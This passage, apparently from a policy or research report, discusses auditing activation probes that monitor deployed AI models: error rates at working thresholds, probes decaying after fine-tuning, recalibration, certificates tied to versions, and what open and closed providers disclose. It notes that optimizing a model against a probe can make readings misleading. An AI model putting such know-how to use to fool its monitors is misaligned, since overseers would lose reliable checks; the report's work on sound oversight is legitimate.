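The developer should state how many real cases the detector misses and how many harmless ones it flags at the threshold used in practice. AUROC can't replace these figures. When Sadhu and colleagues reused an ICS threshold across domains, false-positive rates rose to between 77% and 94%, even though the direction still carried useful information. The auditor also needs an estimate of how common violations are in real use, because when violations are rare, most alarms are false.

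An audit result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still in the activations. A linear correction restored their performance, using activations from the old and new models but no labels. Dingeto cites similar findings by Duan on models with 2 and 7 billion weights. Retesting is still necessary with RECAP, because its effect on Pythia wore off within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning when the heads were left out of training.

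Recalculating a probe often takes little effort. Sadhu and colleagues recalculated one with ten pairs after several rounds of fine-tuning, and the AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. The new probe still needs its own threshold and error rates, so a certificate should name the versions it covers and lapse when the provider replaces either the model or the probe. Optimizing a model or its inputs against a probe can make the readings misleading, so the auditor should also ask whether anyone has done this.

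### What providers make available

Anyone can download a fixed version of an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, read its activations and test a probe on new data, as most researchers who study probes have done. But a company that builds a product on Llama may have fine-tuned it, and an audit of the public weights doesn't cover the changed copy or any probe the company added.

Closed providers offer outsiders much less. Google's paper on misuse probes leaves out the details of the deployed version, and outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude. Neither company's published probe research gives an outside auditor everything needed to certify a deployed probe, and no other closed provider appears to publish that information.

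The obstacle to using probes as evidence is only partly technical. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while people use them, based on evidence from four commercial providers. For fifteen, a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. That rating doesn't mean the method is reliable enough for a regulator, and it assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari also lists the threat of a company lying about which model it is running. An auditor who receives only scores from the provider's computers couldn't rule that out, however good the probe.
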